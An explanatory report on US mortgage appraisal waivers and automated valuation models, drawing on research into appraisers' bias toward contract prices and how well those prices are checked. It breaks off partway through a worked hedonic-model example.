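# What is lost when automation removes the human check: evidence from home appraisals and automated valuation

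## How is a home's value checked before a mortgage is made, and what has been removed?

A home appraisal is a written opinion of a property's market value by a state-licensed or certified appraiser who has no stake in the deal. In the United States, two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them to investors. They long made an appraisal a standard condition of buying a loan, but since the end of 2016 they have dropped that condition for millions of loans through appraisal waivers, which are offers to accept the submitted value of a home without an appraisal. An automated system uses records of past sales and appraisals to select which loans get the offer. Fannie Mae calls its waiver "value acceptance", and Freddie Mac calls its waiver Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE).

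Fannie Mae alone counts 5.34 million loans made without a full appraisal between January 2018 and June 2026, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). The Appraisal Institute is a professional association of appraisers, so it has an interest in the matter. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and has controlled them in conservatorship since 2008, approved the programs that allow such loans before those programs began.

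An appraiser is supposed to collect the same fee whether or not a home sale closes. Nearly everyone else involved gains when it closes. The seller gets paid, the agents and usually the loan officer earn a commission, and the buyer gets the house. Because the two companies removed the appraiser from some loans but not others, American mortgage lending now has a long record of what happens when a model replaces an independent human check.

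### Why a lender needs a value

Suppose a buyer agrees to a contract price of $400,000, pays $80,000 down and borrows $320,000. The loan-to-value ratio, or LTV, is the loan divided by the accepted value of the home. If that value is $400,000, the LTV is 80%. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the home and sell it. The $80,000 gap between loan and value has to cover any fall in prices, the legal costs and the missed payments.

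Suppose the home would actually sell for only $350,000. The true LTV is then $320,000 divided by $350,000, or 91.4%, and the home is worth only $30,000 more than the loan. If prices then fall by 10%, a home really worth $400,000 still sells for $360,000, enough to repay the loan with $40,000 left over. The overvalued home sells for $315,000, which is $5,000 less than the debt even before legal costs. The loan file shows an LTV of 80% in both cases. The buyer of the overvalued home is also worse off, having put down $80,000 and received $30,000 of equity.

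An appraisal below the contract price can reduce the loan, because lenders calculate the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of a purchase on the lower of the two. If a home under contract for $400,000 is appraised at $350,000, an 80% loan falls from $320,000 to $280,000. The buyer must then find another $40,000, negotiate a lower price, accept a loan with a higher LTV and the mortgage insurance that usually comes with it, or give up the purchase.

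### The chain with an appraiser

The lender orders the appraisal, selects the appraiser and reviews the result (FHFA Office of Inspector General, *An Overview of Enterprise Appraisal Waivers*, 2018). Many lenders delegate the ordering to an appraisal management company, which assigns the work to an appraiser. The lender is the appraiser's client, although the borrower normally pays for the appraisal.

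The appraiser visits the home and notes its size, features and condition, then compares it with similar homes nearby that sold recently, adjusting for differences such as a missing garage or a newer kitchen. The appraiser also considers the neighborhood and the state of the market, and reports a single value with the reasoning behind it. The lender reads the report and decides whether the property is adequate security for the loan.

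Since 2012 lenders have also had to upload appraisals to a shared electronic portal, so Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold the reports as data. When a lender sells a loan to either company, it makes promises, called representations and warranties, about the loan, including the home's value. If a promise proves false, the company can make the lender buy the loan back. The lender uses the appraiser's figure to decide whether to lend, and the company uses it to decide whether to buy and guarantee the loan. The home buyer also relies on it, though less formally.

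An appraiser inspects the house and judges what it is worth, and these two jobs can be separated.

### The chain without one

For a waiver, the lender enters the loan, including a value for the home, into the company's automated underwriting system, which at Fannie Mae is Desktop Underwriter. According to Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025), that value is the contract price for a purchase, or the lender's or borrower's own estimate for a refinance.

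Desktop Underwriter first checks whether the loan and property are eligible types. As the FHFA Office of Inspector General described the process in 2018, it then searches the portal for an earlier appraisal of the same address, more than 120 days but less than six years old. It runs that appraisal through Collateral Underwriter, a risk tool that had graded the appraisal's quality when it was first submitted. The system then either offers a waiver or requires the lender to get an appraisal. Because the analytics are proprietary, outsiders cannot tell how far a submitted value can deviate before the system rejects it.

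Freddie Mac's system, Loan Product Advisor, relies more directly on an automated valuation model (AVM), software that estimates a home's value from sales records, property data and past appraisals. Freddie Mac's AVM, Home Value Explorer, blends two estimates. A repeat-sales model takes the home's earlier sale price and adjusts it for how the market has moved since. A hedonic model adds up what buyers have paid for characteristics such as floor area, bedrooms and location. ACE combines the result with other data and with rules that, according to Freddie Mac, identify the vast majority of properties in poor condition. If value and condition both look acceptable, the lender gets the offer.

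Both companies use the model to check the submitted value, not to replace it. In the example, the lender enters $400,000. The model may estimate $385,000 or $410,000, but if the system accepts $400,000, that becomes the market value for the loan, and the LTV is 80%. On a purchase, the submitted value at least comes from negotiation between a buyer and a seller, who usually want opposite things. A refinance has no negotiated price, so the value is an estimate from the borrower or the lender, and both benefit if it is high enough for the loan to qualify.

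A lender that accepts the offer is also released from its promises about the home's value, condition and marketability. It is still responsible for the other data it entered, and it must order an appraisal if it has reason to believe one is warranted. Fannie Mae's current rules exclude homes with a price or estimated value of $1 million or more, buildings with two to four units, manufactured homes, co-operatives and several other categories. The system makes no offer if any lender has uploaded an appraisal of the home within the past 120 days, which should prevent a borrower with a disappointing appraisal from trying again without one.

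Appraisal waivers are attractive because they save time and money. Freddie Mac estimated in 2018 that a waiver let a loan close seven to ten days sooner and saved the borrower $300 to $700. Fannie Mae more recently put the average saving at about $550. The number of appraisers also fell by more than 20% between 2007 and 2017, according to Appraisal Foundation figures cited by the Inspector General, and shortages were worst in rural areas.

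### Between the two extremes

Several types of appraisal remove only part of the appraiser's work. In a desktop appraisal, the appraiser estimates the home's value from listings, public records and photographs, without visiting. In a hybrid appraisal, as the lender JVM Lending describes it on its blog, an inspector who is not an appraiser visits the home, and an appraiser writes the report from a desk.

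A waiver can also come with property data collection, in which a trained person, not necessarily an appraiser, records the home's features and condition but gives no opinion of value. Fannie Mae offers this when a loan qualifies for a waiver but the company wants to know more about the property.

| Option | Who inspects the home | Where the value comes from | Human task removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
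| Traditional appraisal | Appraiser | Appraiser's opinion | None |
| Hybrid appraisal | Trained data collector | Appraiser's opinion, formed at a desk | The appraiser's own visit |
| Desktop appraisal | No one | Appraiser's opinion, formed at a desk | Any visit |
| Waiver plus property data collection | Trained data collector | Contract price or estimate, which a model tests | The opinion of value |
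| Waiver | No one | Contract price or estimate, which a model tests | The visit and the opinion |

The middle options have been slow to catch on. Peck reports in *2026 Market Update*, an article for the appraisers' trade magazine Working RE, that roughly 2% to 3% of the two companies' loans in late 2025 had a waiver with property data collection. The eligibility rules are already broad, so Peck attributes the low share to operational friction and lenders' caution. The visit adds a step for lenders and a charge for borrowers. Nobody seems to have good counts of hybrid appraisals, because the public data record property data collection only when it accompanied a waiver.

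### How waivers spread

Appraisal waivers are older than the current programs. Freddie Mac offered them from 1999 and Fannie Mae from 2001, both using AVMs, and some of those loans got an exterior-only inspection instead. Working RE's *Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers* reports the Appraisal Institute's claim that as many as 30% of the loans the two companies held when they entered conservatorship in 2008 had such waivers. The Institute opposes waivers, but if the figure is roughly right, the years after the crash, when waivers were rare, were more the exception than the norm.

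Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then used data from past appraisals in a new attempt to waive the appraisal requirement. In 2010 the FHFA told the two companies to standardize appraisal data, and by 2018 the appraisal portal held more than 29 million reports. Fannie Mae began offering its current waiver on refinances in December 2016 and on purchases in August 2017. Freddie Mac followed in June 2017 for refinances and September 2017 for purchases. Both limited purchase waivers to loans with a loan-to-value ratio of 80% or less.

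Lenders rarely used appraisal waivers at first. In March 2018 Fannie Mae offered waivers on about 10% of the mortgages submitted to it, and lenders took up about 7% of those offers. In January 2018 Freddie Mac offered them on 3.7% of submitted mortgages, and lenders took up about 25%. At both companies, fewer than one submitted loan in a hundred went ahead on a waiver. The Inspector General judged the risks small because the programs were modest in size and had strict eligibility standards. The FHFA expected offers on purchase loans to stay below a certain ceiling, but the number is redacted in the published white paper.

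Appraisal waivers became much more common during the pandemic. On March 29, 2020, Freddie Mac brought its waiver rules close to Fannie Mae's, partly to reduce contact between people during a sale. It raised its limit for refinances without cash out from 80% to 90% LTV, and began allowing waivers on refinances in which the owner takes out cash, up to 70% LTV on a main home. Interest rates were very low, and owners were refinancing in huge numbers. *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds* (Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu, 2022), a working paper by FHFA economists, found that the share of Freddie Mac's cash-out refinances with a waiver rose from virtually none in March 2020 to around 35% that November. Across both companies and all loan types, the share with a waiver peaked at nearly 50% in March 2021.

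On October 28, 2024, the FHFA announced the next expansion of appraisal waivers, this time for purchases. The limit for a plain waiver would rise from 80% to 90% LTV, and the limit for a waiver with property data collection from 80% to 97%. The FHFA said the change would particularly help first-time and low- to moderate-income buyers, and promised appropriate risk controls. Fannie Mae put the new limits into Desktop Underwriter in January 2025. Fannie Mae's *Appraisal Waivers* (2020) had already allowed waivers up to 97% LTV for lower-income buyers in selected rural areas.

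The higher limits leave lenders less margin for error in a home's value. At the old limit, a $50,000 overvaluation of the $400,000 home left the lender with a thin margin. At 90%, the buyer can borrow $360,000, so if the home is worth $350,000, the true LTV is 103% and the loan exceeds the collateral on the day it is made. At 97%, the loan is $388,000 and the true LTV is 111%. Mortgage insurance would absorb part of a loss at these levels, and a waiver is unavailable if the insurer requires an appraisal.

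Appraisers reacted badly to the news. *FHFA's Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers*, by Peck, quotes one who wrote on Facebook, "I don't see how our profession survives this onslaught." The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the trade body for estate agents, also objected. In a letter of December 10, 2024, it asked the FHFA to halt the expansion until there had been more analysis and public comment, though it accepted that waivers suit some low-risk loans (NAR, 2024).

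Since then, the pressure has mostly been toward fewer appraisals. *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Trump, 2026), an executive order of March 13, directed agencies to consider changes to mortgage rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Executive Order Boosts Rural Mortgage Access by Cutting Red Tape*, these include wider use of desktop and hybrid appraisals, valuation models and AI tools, and lighter appraisal requirements for low-risk loans. Dodd Frank Update's *Trade groups urge FHFA to streamline appraisal requirements* (2026) reports that a coalition of financial trade groups urged the FHFA on May 29 to move ahead with such changes. In September, *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) described lenders relying on waivers to avoid delays and fee spikes as a new reporting format, mandatory from November 2, shrank an aging pool of appraisers.

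### How many loans now go without an appraisal

The best running count of appraisal waivers comes from the Housing Center of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, and the Appraisal Institute relays it to its members. The share of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans with a waiver rose from 16% in June 2025 to 23% in October, 26% in February 2026 and 28% in March. The March share was 32% at Freddie Mac and 25% at Fannie Mae.

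The shares behind these totals vary widely by type of loan. The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026) gives the AEI breakdown for February 2026, in percent of each company's loans. Three of the property-data figures below are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

| Loan purpose | Company | Appraisal | Waiver | Waiver plus property data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
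| Purchase | Freddie Mac | 77.6 | 19.9 | 2.5 |
| Purchase | Fannie Mae | 85.7 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Refinance, no cash out | Freddie Mac | 50.6 | 47.6 | 1.8 |
| Refinance, no cash out | Fannie Mae | 49.1 | 47.4 | 3.5 |
| Refinance, cash out | Freddie Mac | 70.8 | 27.3 | 1.9 |
| Refinance, cash out | Fannie Mae | 73.4 | 20.5 | 6.2 |

So appraisers are still used in about four purchases in five, but in only about half of the refinances that just change the rate or term. The overall share of loans with waivers rises and falls with the amount of refinancing, so it is a poor guide to how permissive the rules are. The Appraisal Institute's *The GSE Risk Barometer* (2025) described purchase waivers as well below their highs of March 2021, but it seems to compare a purchase figure with a peak made up largely of refinances. Bosshardt and colleagues found waivers on only around 10% of purchase loans in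 mid-2021, compared with around 60% of refinances without cash out. On that evidence, purchase waivers are at least as common now as they were in the boom, and at Freddie Mac they are about twice as common as the 2021 average for the two companies.

The share of mortgages with appraisal waivers has probably fallen since March 2026, the latest month the Appraisal Institute cited in August. Fannie Mae (2026) estimates that refinances made up 48% of new mortgage lending in the first quarter of 2026 and 27% in the second. If waivers cover about 40% of refinances and 15% of purchases, roughly their recent rates, that shift alone would lower the overall share from about 27% to about 22%.

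The 2025 expansion extended appraisal waivers to Fannie Mae purchase loans with a combined LTV (counting any second mortgage) between 80% and 90%. The share of these loans with waivers rose from 2% in February 2025 to about 15% in June, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Waiver Rates in a Post-Pandemic World* (2025), and to about 17% in September, according to AEI data. It had fallen to about 9% by November, according to the Appraisal Institute (2026), and was at the same level in March 2026, according to AEI data.

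It is unclear whether Fannie Mae became choosier that autumn or AEI changed what it counts. A real halving in one band should have lowered Fannie Mae's overall waiver share for purchases, by about 1.6 points if the band made up a fifth of purchase loans. The share fell only 0.5 points, from 11.9% in September to 11.4% in February, which makes a change of measure more likely. However, both the higher and lower figures are reported with the same starting point of 2% in February 2025, which a new definition would probably have changed too, unless AEI carried the old number over. The lower figure, 9%, is safer to use because it is more recent and appears in both later reports. It is still more than four times the share in early 2025.

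## How well did human appraisers catch wrong values?

Lenders base a home purchase loan on the lower of the appraised value and the contract price, so an appraisal changes the loan only if it is below the contract price. *Disclosure Dilemmas* (Doerner, Seiler and Suandi, 2025), a working paper by FHFA economists, found that 89.2% of appraisals matched or exceeded the contract price, which means only about 11% were below it.

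The sample was 84,474 appraisals in South Carolina between January 2022 and mid-2024, so the figure is not national. Older national samples contain a smaller share of low appraisals. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, found that 7.9% of 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017 were low. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found low appraisals in 6% of 1.3 million loan applications from 2013 to 2015. Both national samples include applications that never became loans. Records of completed loans alone would miss low appraisals that ended a sale or brought down its price.

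Appraisers object to between 6 and 11 of every 100 purchases. That rate could be right if most buyers and sellers agree on sensible prices, but the appraised values cluster oddly around the contract price. In the Philadelphia Fed's data, 29.5% of appraisals equaled the contract price to the dollar, 25.6% were above it by no more than 1%, and only 0.7% were below it by no more than 1%. If these small differences were honest disagreements, they should be about as common below the contract price as above it.

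Fannie Mae has questioned whether appraisals do much to limit risk. It has an interest in doing so because it runs an appraisal waiver program, but the evidence for its doubt is fairly strong.

### Appraisers who did not know the price

The most direct test used homes that two appraisers valued, only one of whom knew the contract price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, found 8,533 such homes, all of which Fannie Mae owned after a foreclosure. Fannie Mae hired a local appraiser to help it market the home. After Fannie Mae and a buyer agreed on a price, the buyer's lender hired a second appraiser, who received the contract. The two appraisals took place within six months of each other, between 2012 and 2015, and nobody repaired or altered the home in between.

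Of the appraisers who did not know the contract price, 55.3% valued the home below it, compared with 7.3% of those who did know. The informed appraisers matched the price exactly in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the uninformed. On average, the informed appraisers' values were 5.7% higher, or 4.2% higher after adjusting for the rise in local prices between the two appraisals. The published version of *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* puts the difference at 4.2% to 8.3%.

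An appraiser chooses comparable sales, adjusts their prices, and then weights the results to reach a single value. The table shows the share of homes whose figure at each stage was below the contract price.

| Stage | Appraiser did not know the price | Appraiser knew the price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price of the comparable sales | 32.3% | 19.3% |
| Average after adjustments | 45.9% | 17.8% |
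| Final appraised value | 55.3% | 7.3% |

Many of the foreclosed homes were among the cheapest in their neighborhoods, so the comparable homes had usually sold for more, and adjustments should have brought those prices down. The uninformed appraisers' adjustments lowered the average from 8.4% to 2.3% above the contract price, while the informed appraisers' adjustments lowered it only from 7.9% to 5.9%. Weighting then removed most of the remaining low values.

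Learning the contract price cannot explain the result, even though that price is evidence of what a home is worth and gives an appraiser good reason to move toward it. Suppose an appraiser thinks a home is worth $350,000, learns that the buyer has agreed to pay $400,000, and gives the two figures equal weight. The new estimate is $375,000, still below the contract price. A weighted average of two different numbers always lies between them, so weighing the contract price as evidence narrows a shortfall without closing it. Apart from the effects of rounding and a rise in local prices that averaged 1.6%, the share of low values should have stayed near 55%.

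This evidence warrants some caution because foreclosed homes are unusual, and an appraiser helping an owner to market a home may be more conservative than one working for a lender. Three of the paper's four authors also worked at Fannie Mae, which began its current waivers two months after the paper's date. But the same paper examined 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals and found 92.4% at or above the contract price, almost exactly the same share as among the informed appraisers of foreclosed homes. The Philadelphia Fed's economists, who had no waiver program to defend, found much the same pattern.

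The paired appraisals also give a rare measure of how consistently appraisers describe a house. On six-point scales, the two appraisers gave the same rating for condition only 55.9% of the time and for quality of construction 60.1% of the time. They reported different numbers of bedrooms in 8.7% of cases, and floor areas that differed by more than 1% in 59.4%. The informed appraisers rated condition and quality slightly more favorably, but most of the disagreement went in both directions, so what a lender learned from a visit depended partly on which appraiser made it.

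### How a low value becomes a matching one

The study of 6.5 million appraisals, by the same four authors, describes this process in ordinary sales. Suppose that, after adjustments, three comparable sales suggest values of $385,000, $395,000 and $402,000 for a home under contract at $400,000. Their average is $394,000, which would be a low appraisal. An appraiser who ignores the first sale and puts about 70% of the weight on the third arrives at $400,000. Every number in the report can be accurate, and the appraiser is free to choose the weights.

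The appraisers' own weights put 92.1% of the values at or above the contract price, compared with 74.8% under equal weights, a difference of more than 1.1 million homes. (The "additional 23%" in the version that Eriksen and colleagues published in 2019 appears to be this change, expressed as a percentage of 74.8.) When the equally weighted average was below the contract price, appraisers weighted the value up to at least that price 69% of the time. When the average was above the contract price, they weighted the value down to below that price less than 0.5% of the time.

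Appraisers can have legitimate reasons to weight comparable sales unequally. The nearest or most similar sale may deserve more weight, and appraisers tend to round to the nearest thousand dollars. Eriksen and colleagues controlled for these factors and for each appraiser's general habits, and the result barely changed. When the average was below the contract price, appraisers were about 73 percentage points more likely to choose weights that raised the value.

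Appraisers can also make a larger upward adjustment seem justified by describing a comparable home as smaller or plainer than it is. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu looked for this in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, using 3.5 million loan applications from 2013 to 2017. For 98% of properties, at least one of seven attributes varied between reports, though much of that could be carelessness. The later *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examined properties that the same appraiser had described more than once. It found that some appraisers understated a comparable home's features when the contract price was above a model's estimate. Among highly leveraged borrowers, those whose appraisals had inconsistent descriptions were 9.8% more likely to become seriously delinquent.

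### Why appraisers confirm the price

Calem and colleagues offer a simple model of the appraiser's choice. Let *P* be the contract price, *a* the appraiser's honest estimate and *r* the value the appraiser reports. When *a* is below *P*, the appraiser chooses *r* to minimize

*b*(*P* − *r*) + *d*(*r* − *a*)²

The first term is the expected cost of losing the sale, which grows with the shortfall the appraiser reports. The second is the expected cost of lending against an overstated value, which grows slowly at first and then faster. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives *r* = *a* + *b*/2*d*, and the appraiser never needs to report more than *P*.

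Suppose *b*/2*d* is $20,000 on the $400,000 home. An appraiser who privately estimates $385,000 reports $400,000, and one who estimates $350,000 reports $370,000. Reports therefore hide small overvaluations and understate large ones, which the paper calls information loss. A lender who sees $370,000 still learns that the appraiser's estimate was below $400,000, but one who sees $400,000 cannot tell whether the appraiser privately estimated $400,000 or $385,000.

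In the model, an appraiser acts for the lender, who wants the loan to close. The pressure comes largely from the rule that lenders must use the lower of the appraised value and the contract price. Under this rule, an appraisal even slightly below the contract price can force the lender to change the terms, when it could otherwise accept a little more risk and make the loan anyway.

Mortgage insurance becomes more expensive in steps, at loan-to-value ratios of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. A buyer at exactly 80% crosses a step if the appraisal is even slightly below the purchase price, while a buyer at 79% has some room. If appraisers respond to the harm that a low value would do, they should report fewer low values at 80%. In the Philadelphia Fed's data, appraisals were low for 10.1% of applicants at 79%, 5.2% at 80% and 9.3% at 81%. Appraisals that exactly matched the purchase price were also more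 common at the steps than on either side of them, and this held among the reports of individual appraisers.

Buyers stretching to reach a step might also bid less, which would justify fewer low appraisals. Calem and colleagues tested this by comparing contract prices with an AVM's values, corrected for the AVM's lag behind the market. Among loans above 80% LTV, the contract price exceeded the AVM's value for 49.0% of buyers at a step and 51.7% of the others. The rate of low appraisals differed much more, at 4.8% for buyers at a step and 9.1% for the others, so lower bids seem to explain only part of the difference.

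Appraisers also depend on repeat business. In the 6.5-million-appraisal study, when the average of the comparable sales was below the contract price, the same appraiser was 1.9 percentage points more likely to confirm the price for the loan officer they worked with most, and 2.4 points more likely for the real estate broker they worked with most. The effect was stronger when the shortfall was large. At 5% or more, the appraiser was 17.8% more likely to confirm the price for their most frequent loan officer. But appraisers mostly confirmed the price for everyone, and these effects are small by comparison, so favors to particular clients cannot be the main explanation.

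The information loss appears to matter for defaults. Calem and colleagues followed loans made between 2003 and 2009, of which 4.5% fell at least 120 days behind within three years. The rate was 0.73 to 0.78 percentage points higher for loans with an appraisal exactly equal to the sale price than for otherwise similar loans. A higher appraisal predicted fewer defaults when it was above the sale price, but the appraisal's size did not predict defaults when it was at or below the price. In both groups, an AVM's estimate predicted defaults better than the appraisal did.

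This comparison is somewhat unfair to appraisers. It includes only completed loans, so it leaves out sales that fell through because of low appraisals, and it records only the reduced price when buyers and sellers renegotiated. The paper acknowledges that such data cannot show how many defaults appraisers prevented.

### Appraisal inflation before 2008

Appraisers had even less independence during the housing boom. Lenders could choose them directly, and some appraisers lost business after reporting values below the contract price. In 2007 only about 2% of appraisals on Fannie Mae's purchase loans were below the sale price.

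The best-known estimate of the resulting inflation comes from Griffin and Maturana's 2016 study of loans in private securities, the bonds that banks assembled without a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. *Appraisal Inflation and Private Mortgage Securitization* (Diop, Yavas and Zhu, 2021) reports their finding that 45% of appraisals in the boom were at least 5% above an AVM's estimate.

That figure depends on the model being correct. An appraiser may have seen a new kitchen that was missing from the model's data, in which case the higher value was the better one. Random error in the model also creates apparent inflation. If a model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10%, perfectly accurate appraisals will be at least 5% above the model about 31% of the time. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of inflation, and its size depends on how accurate the model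 was. But random error should not predict which borrowers default, and several studies, including Griffin and Maturana's, found that loans with apparently inflated appraisals defaulted more often.

Diop and colleagues studied refinance loans too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. They instead compared each appraisal with the home's next sale price, adjusted back to the date of the loan with a local price index. For loans exactly at the LTV steps, appraisals were about 3.1 percentage points more inflated on loans that lenders sold to investors than on similar loans that they kept. The sold loans were also more likely to default, and their interest rates did not reflect the added risk. The difference came mainly from cash-out refinances. The paper is a preliminary draft, but its results suggest that some lenders could recognize a bad appraisal and sold the loan to investors.

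Refinances have no contract price, so neither the appraiser nor a reviewer has a negotiated figure to compare with the value. According to Calem and colleagues, an earlier study of Fannie Mae refinances by Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao compared appraisals with later sale prices and found that the appraisals were more than 5% too high on average. This matters for waivers, which are much more common on refinances than on purchases. Appraisers may well have a worse record on refinances than on purchases, though most of the evidence predates the reforms.

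### What the 2009 code of conduct changed

Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, sued eAppraiseIT, an appraisal management company that worked for the lender Washington Mutual, accusing it of pushing appraisers to support inflated prices. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHFA later agreed with him on the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which took effect in May 2009. It prohibited lenders and others from influencing appraisers, required lenders to keep their loan staff out of ordering appraisals, and gave borrowers a right to see the report promptly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 wrote these rules into law for mortgage lending generally. Many lenders complied by hiring appraisal management companies as intermediaries between them and appraisers.

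In Eriksen and colleagues' data on Fannie Mae's completed purchase loans, low appraisals rose from about 2% in 2007 to 6% in 2009, then fell to 4% by 2015. House prices were falling in 2009, which would have produced more low appraisals even without a new code, so Ding and Nakamura (2016) used jumbo loans as a comparison group. These loans were too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy and so were not subject to the code. Appraisal bias fell on the loans that the code covered relative to the jumbo loans, according to the summary of the study in Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2017), an earlier version of the Philadelphia Fed paper.

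So the code probably helped, but not much. In the Philadelphia Fed's combined data, 25% to 30% of appraisals exactly equaled the contract price in every year from 2007 to 2015. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, still found bias in appraisals from 2015 and 2016. Appraisal management companies made a similarly small difference. In the study of 6.5 million appraisals, the same appraiser was 3.3 percentage points less likely to confirm the contract price when working through a management company. When the average of the comparable sales was below the contract price, appraisers working through these companies still weighted the value upward 68.7% of the time.

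Under the code, lenders still gave the appraiser the contract and still had to use the lower of the contract price and the appraised value. Loan officers and agents may still ask an appraiser to consider more comparable sales or correct an error. Such requests are legal and often reasonable, but they create unpaid work for the appraiser, who can usually avoid it by confirming the price.

The South Carolina study shows how appraisers responded more recently to unwelcome information. In February 2023 the state's real estate commission adopted a form that requires sellers to disclose past flooding, flood repairs and federal disaster aid. Doerner and colleagues compared census tracts that had more than $250,000 in past flood insurance claims with the rest of the state. After the change, appraised values in the flood-damaged tracts rose by 1.6% relative to the rest of the state, although one would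 expect the disclosures to lower values there, or at least not to raise them. The ratio of appraised value to contract price did not change measurably, which suggests that the appraisers were following prices.

Appraisers also used fewer comparable sales from flood zones, wrote fewer negative words about the property and made smaller adjustments. The most experienced appraisers raised their values less and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to report a low value, against a rate of 12.2% before the change. Overall, low appraisals became 1.9 percentage points more common in the flood-damaged tracts, although the trends in the two groups of tracts may already have differed slightly. The study has no data on what individual sellers disclosed, so it cannot show that any particular appraiser ignored a flood. It does suggest that experience matters and that an average appraiser will not reliably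 correct a price that buyers and sellers have set too high.

### What buyers gain from a low appraisal

Low appraisals are uncommon but have large effects. Most purchase contracts let the buyer withdraw if the appraisal is below the price, which puts the buyer in a strong position to ask for a reduction. Calem and colleagues found that buyers and sellers lowered the price in 58% of the sales that went ahead after a low appraisal, compared with 2% of other sales. When the low appraisal would have pushed the buyer into a more expensive loan-to-value band, the share was 71%. The median saving was $6,000, or 2.5% of the price.

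Research at Fannie Mae produced similar results. Fout and Yao (2016), as the Philadelphia Fed papers report, found that a low appraisal raised the probability of a price cut from 8% to 51%. It had a smaller effect on whether the sale happened, as 32% of sales with a low appraisal fell through, compared with 25% overall. A later study by Fout and colleagues also found that more than half of low appraisals led to a lower price, according to *The Appraisal Mechanism* (Zhu, 2025).

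These figures give a rough estimate of what buyers get from the appraisals they pay for. In 100 purchases, about 8 appraisals are low, and perhaps 3 or 4 of those lead to a lower price. The median cut of 2.5% saves the buyer of a $400,000 home $10,000, for a total of $30,000 to $40,000. One hundred appraisals at $550 each cost $55,000. The average cut is probably larger than the median, so the total savings and the total cost are roughly comparable. However, the savings come at the sellers' expense, and this estimate leaves out the protection that appraisals give lenders.

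Zhu provides evidence that appraisals affect prices. In a sample of 6.2 million purchases from 2018 to 2022, 25 additional nearby cash sales lowered the appraised values of homes bought with mortgages by 1.39% and their sale prices by 1.38%. Cash buyers, who need no appraisal, paid about the same as before. The effect was strongest for low-income, first-time and minority buyers, who benefited most from renegotiating the price when the sale still went through.

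But this study also shows how a low appraisal can be wrong. Cash buyers pay about 11% less on average, because sellers accept a discount for speed and certainty. An appraiser who uses those sales as comparables will undervalue a home bought with a mortgage, even though its price was reasonable. Some of these sales then fall through, and in areas with many cash sales, Zhu found more approved mortgages that borrowers never took up. Lawsuits have also accused appraisers of undervaluing homes because of race. The number of low appraisals therefore doesn't measure how many overvaluations appraisers caught.

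### How much the check depended on independence

An independent check needs a person who has no stake in the outcome and does not share the errors of what is being checked. The 2009 code dealt mainly with the stake. At its peak, it may have added about 4 low appraisals per 100 purchases, though part of that rise came from falling house prices. In the repeat-appraisal study, not knowing the contract price made a difference of 48 per 100. The samples are different, but the gap is so large that it seems safe to conclude that appraisers lost most of their independence when they saw the contract price.

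Hiding the contract price from appraisers would create a different problem. Only 60.6% of the uninformed appraisers came within 10% of the contract price, so a lender that reduced every loan after a low value would disrupt more than half of all purchases, many of them over ordinary disagreement. Eriksen and colleagues recommend withholding the price and letting appraisers report a range instead of a single figure. Calem and colleagues suggest that lenders could calculate the LTV from the contract price alone and treat the appraisal as separate evidence about risk. Appraisers would then have less reason to avoid reporting a low value, because it would not endanger the sale.

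Waivers remove the appraiser, but only from loans for which the companies' data support the submitted value. In the 6.5-million-appraisal study, 13.4% of appraisals were low when Fannie Mae's model valued the home below the contract price, compared with 3.2% when it valued the home above that price. If waived loans resemble the second group, waiving appraisals on 100 purchases would mean about three fewer low appraisals and one or two fewer price cuts for buyers. These numbers may be higher, because the system may also accept some contract prices above the model's value. Some of the missed low appraisals would have been mistakes by the appraiser, and others would have reflected something the appraiser saw in the house that the model had no data on.

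## How accurate are automated valuations, and where do they fail?

Appraisers who know the contract price value the home at or above it about nine times in ten. An AVM could therefore be fairly inaccurate and still be a better check on the price, as long as it does not repeat the errors of the buyer, the seller and the appraiser. Whether it repeats them depends largely on its inputs.

### How a model values a house

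The simplest AVMs are hedonic models, which price a home by its features. A common form is

ln *P* = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *γ* + *δ* + *ε*

Here ln *P* is the natural logarithm of the sale price, and *α* is the log price of a reference home. Each *x* is a recorded feature, such as floor area or age, and the *β* in front of it is the change in log price for one more unit of that feature. The location adds *γ* and the month of sale adds *δ*. The error, *ε*, is the rest of the log price. Software finds the values of *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ* that minimize the sum of squared errors on past sales, then uses them to value homes that have not sold.

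*Learning Real Estate Automated Valuation Models from Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Bergadano, Bertilone and colleagues, 2019) describes an older form of valuation model that adds a fixed amount of money for each feature, so an extra bathroom adds as much to a cheap house as to an expensive one. If the model uses the logarithm of the price instead, an extra bathroom adds the same percentage to both.

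The calculation below applies invented but plausible coefficients to the home under contract at $400,000. It assumes that the reference home is new, with 1,500 square feet and one bathroom, in an average neighborhood and an average month.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution to log price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference home | *α* | 12.60 |
| 300 extra square feet | 300 × 0.0005 | +0.15 |
| Second bathroom | 1 × 0.06 | +0.06 |
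| Age of 40 years | 40 × −0.002 | −0.08 |
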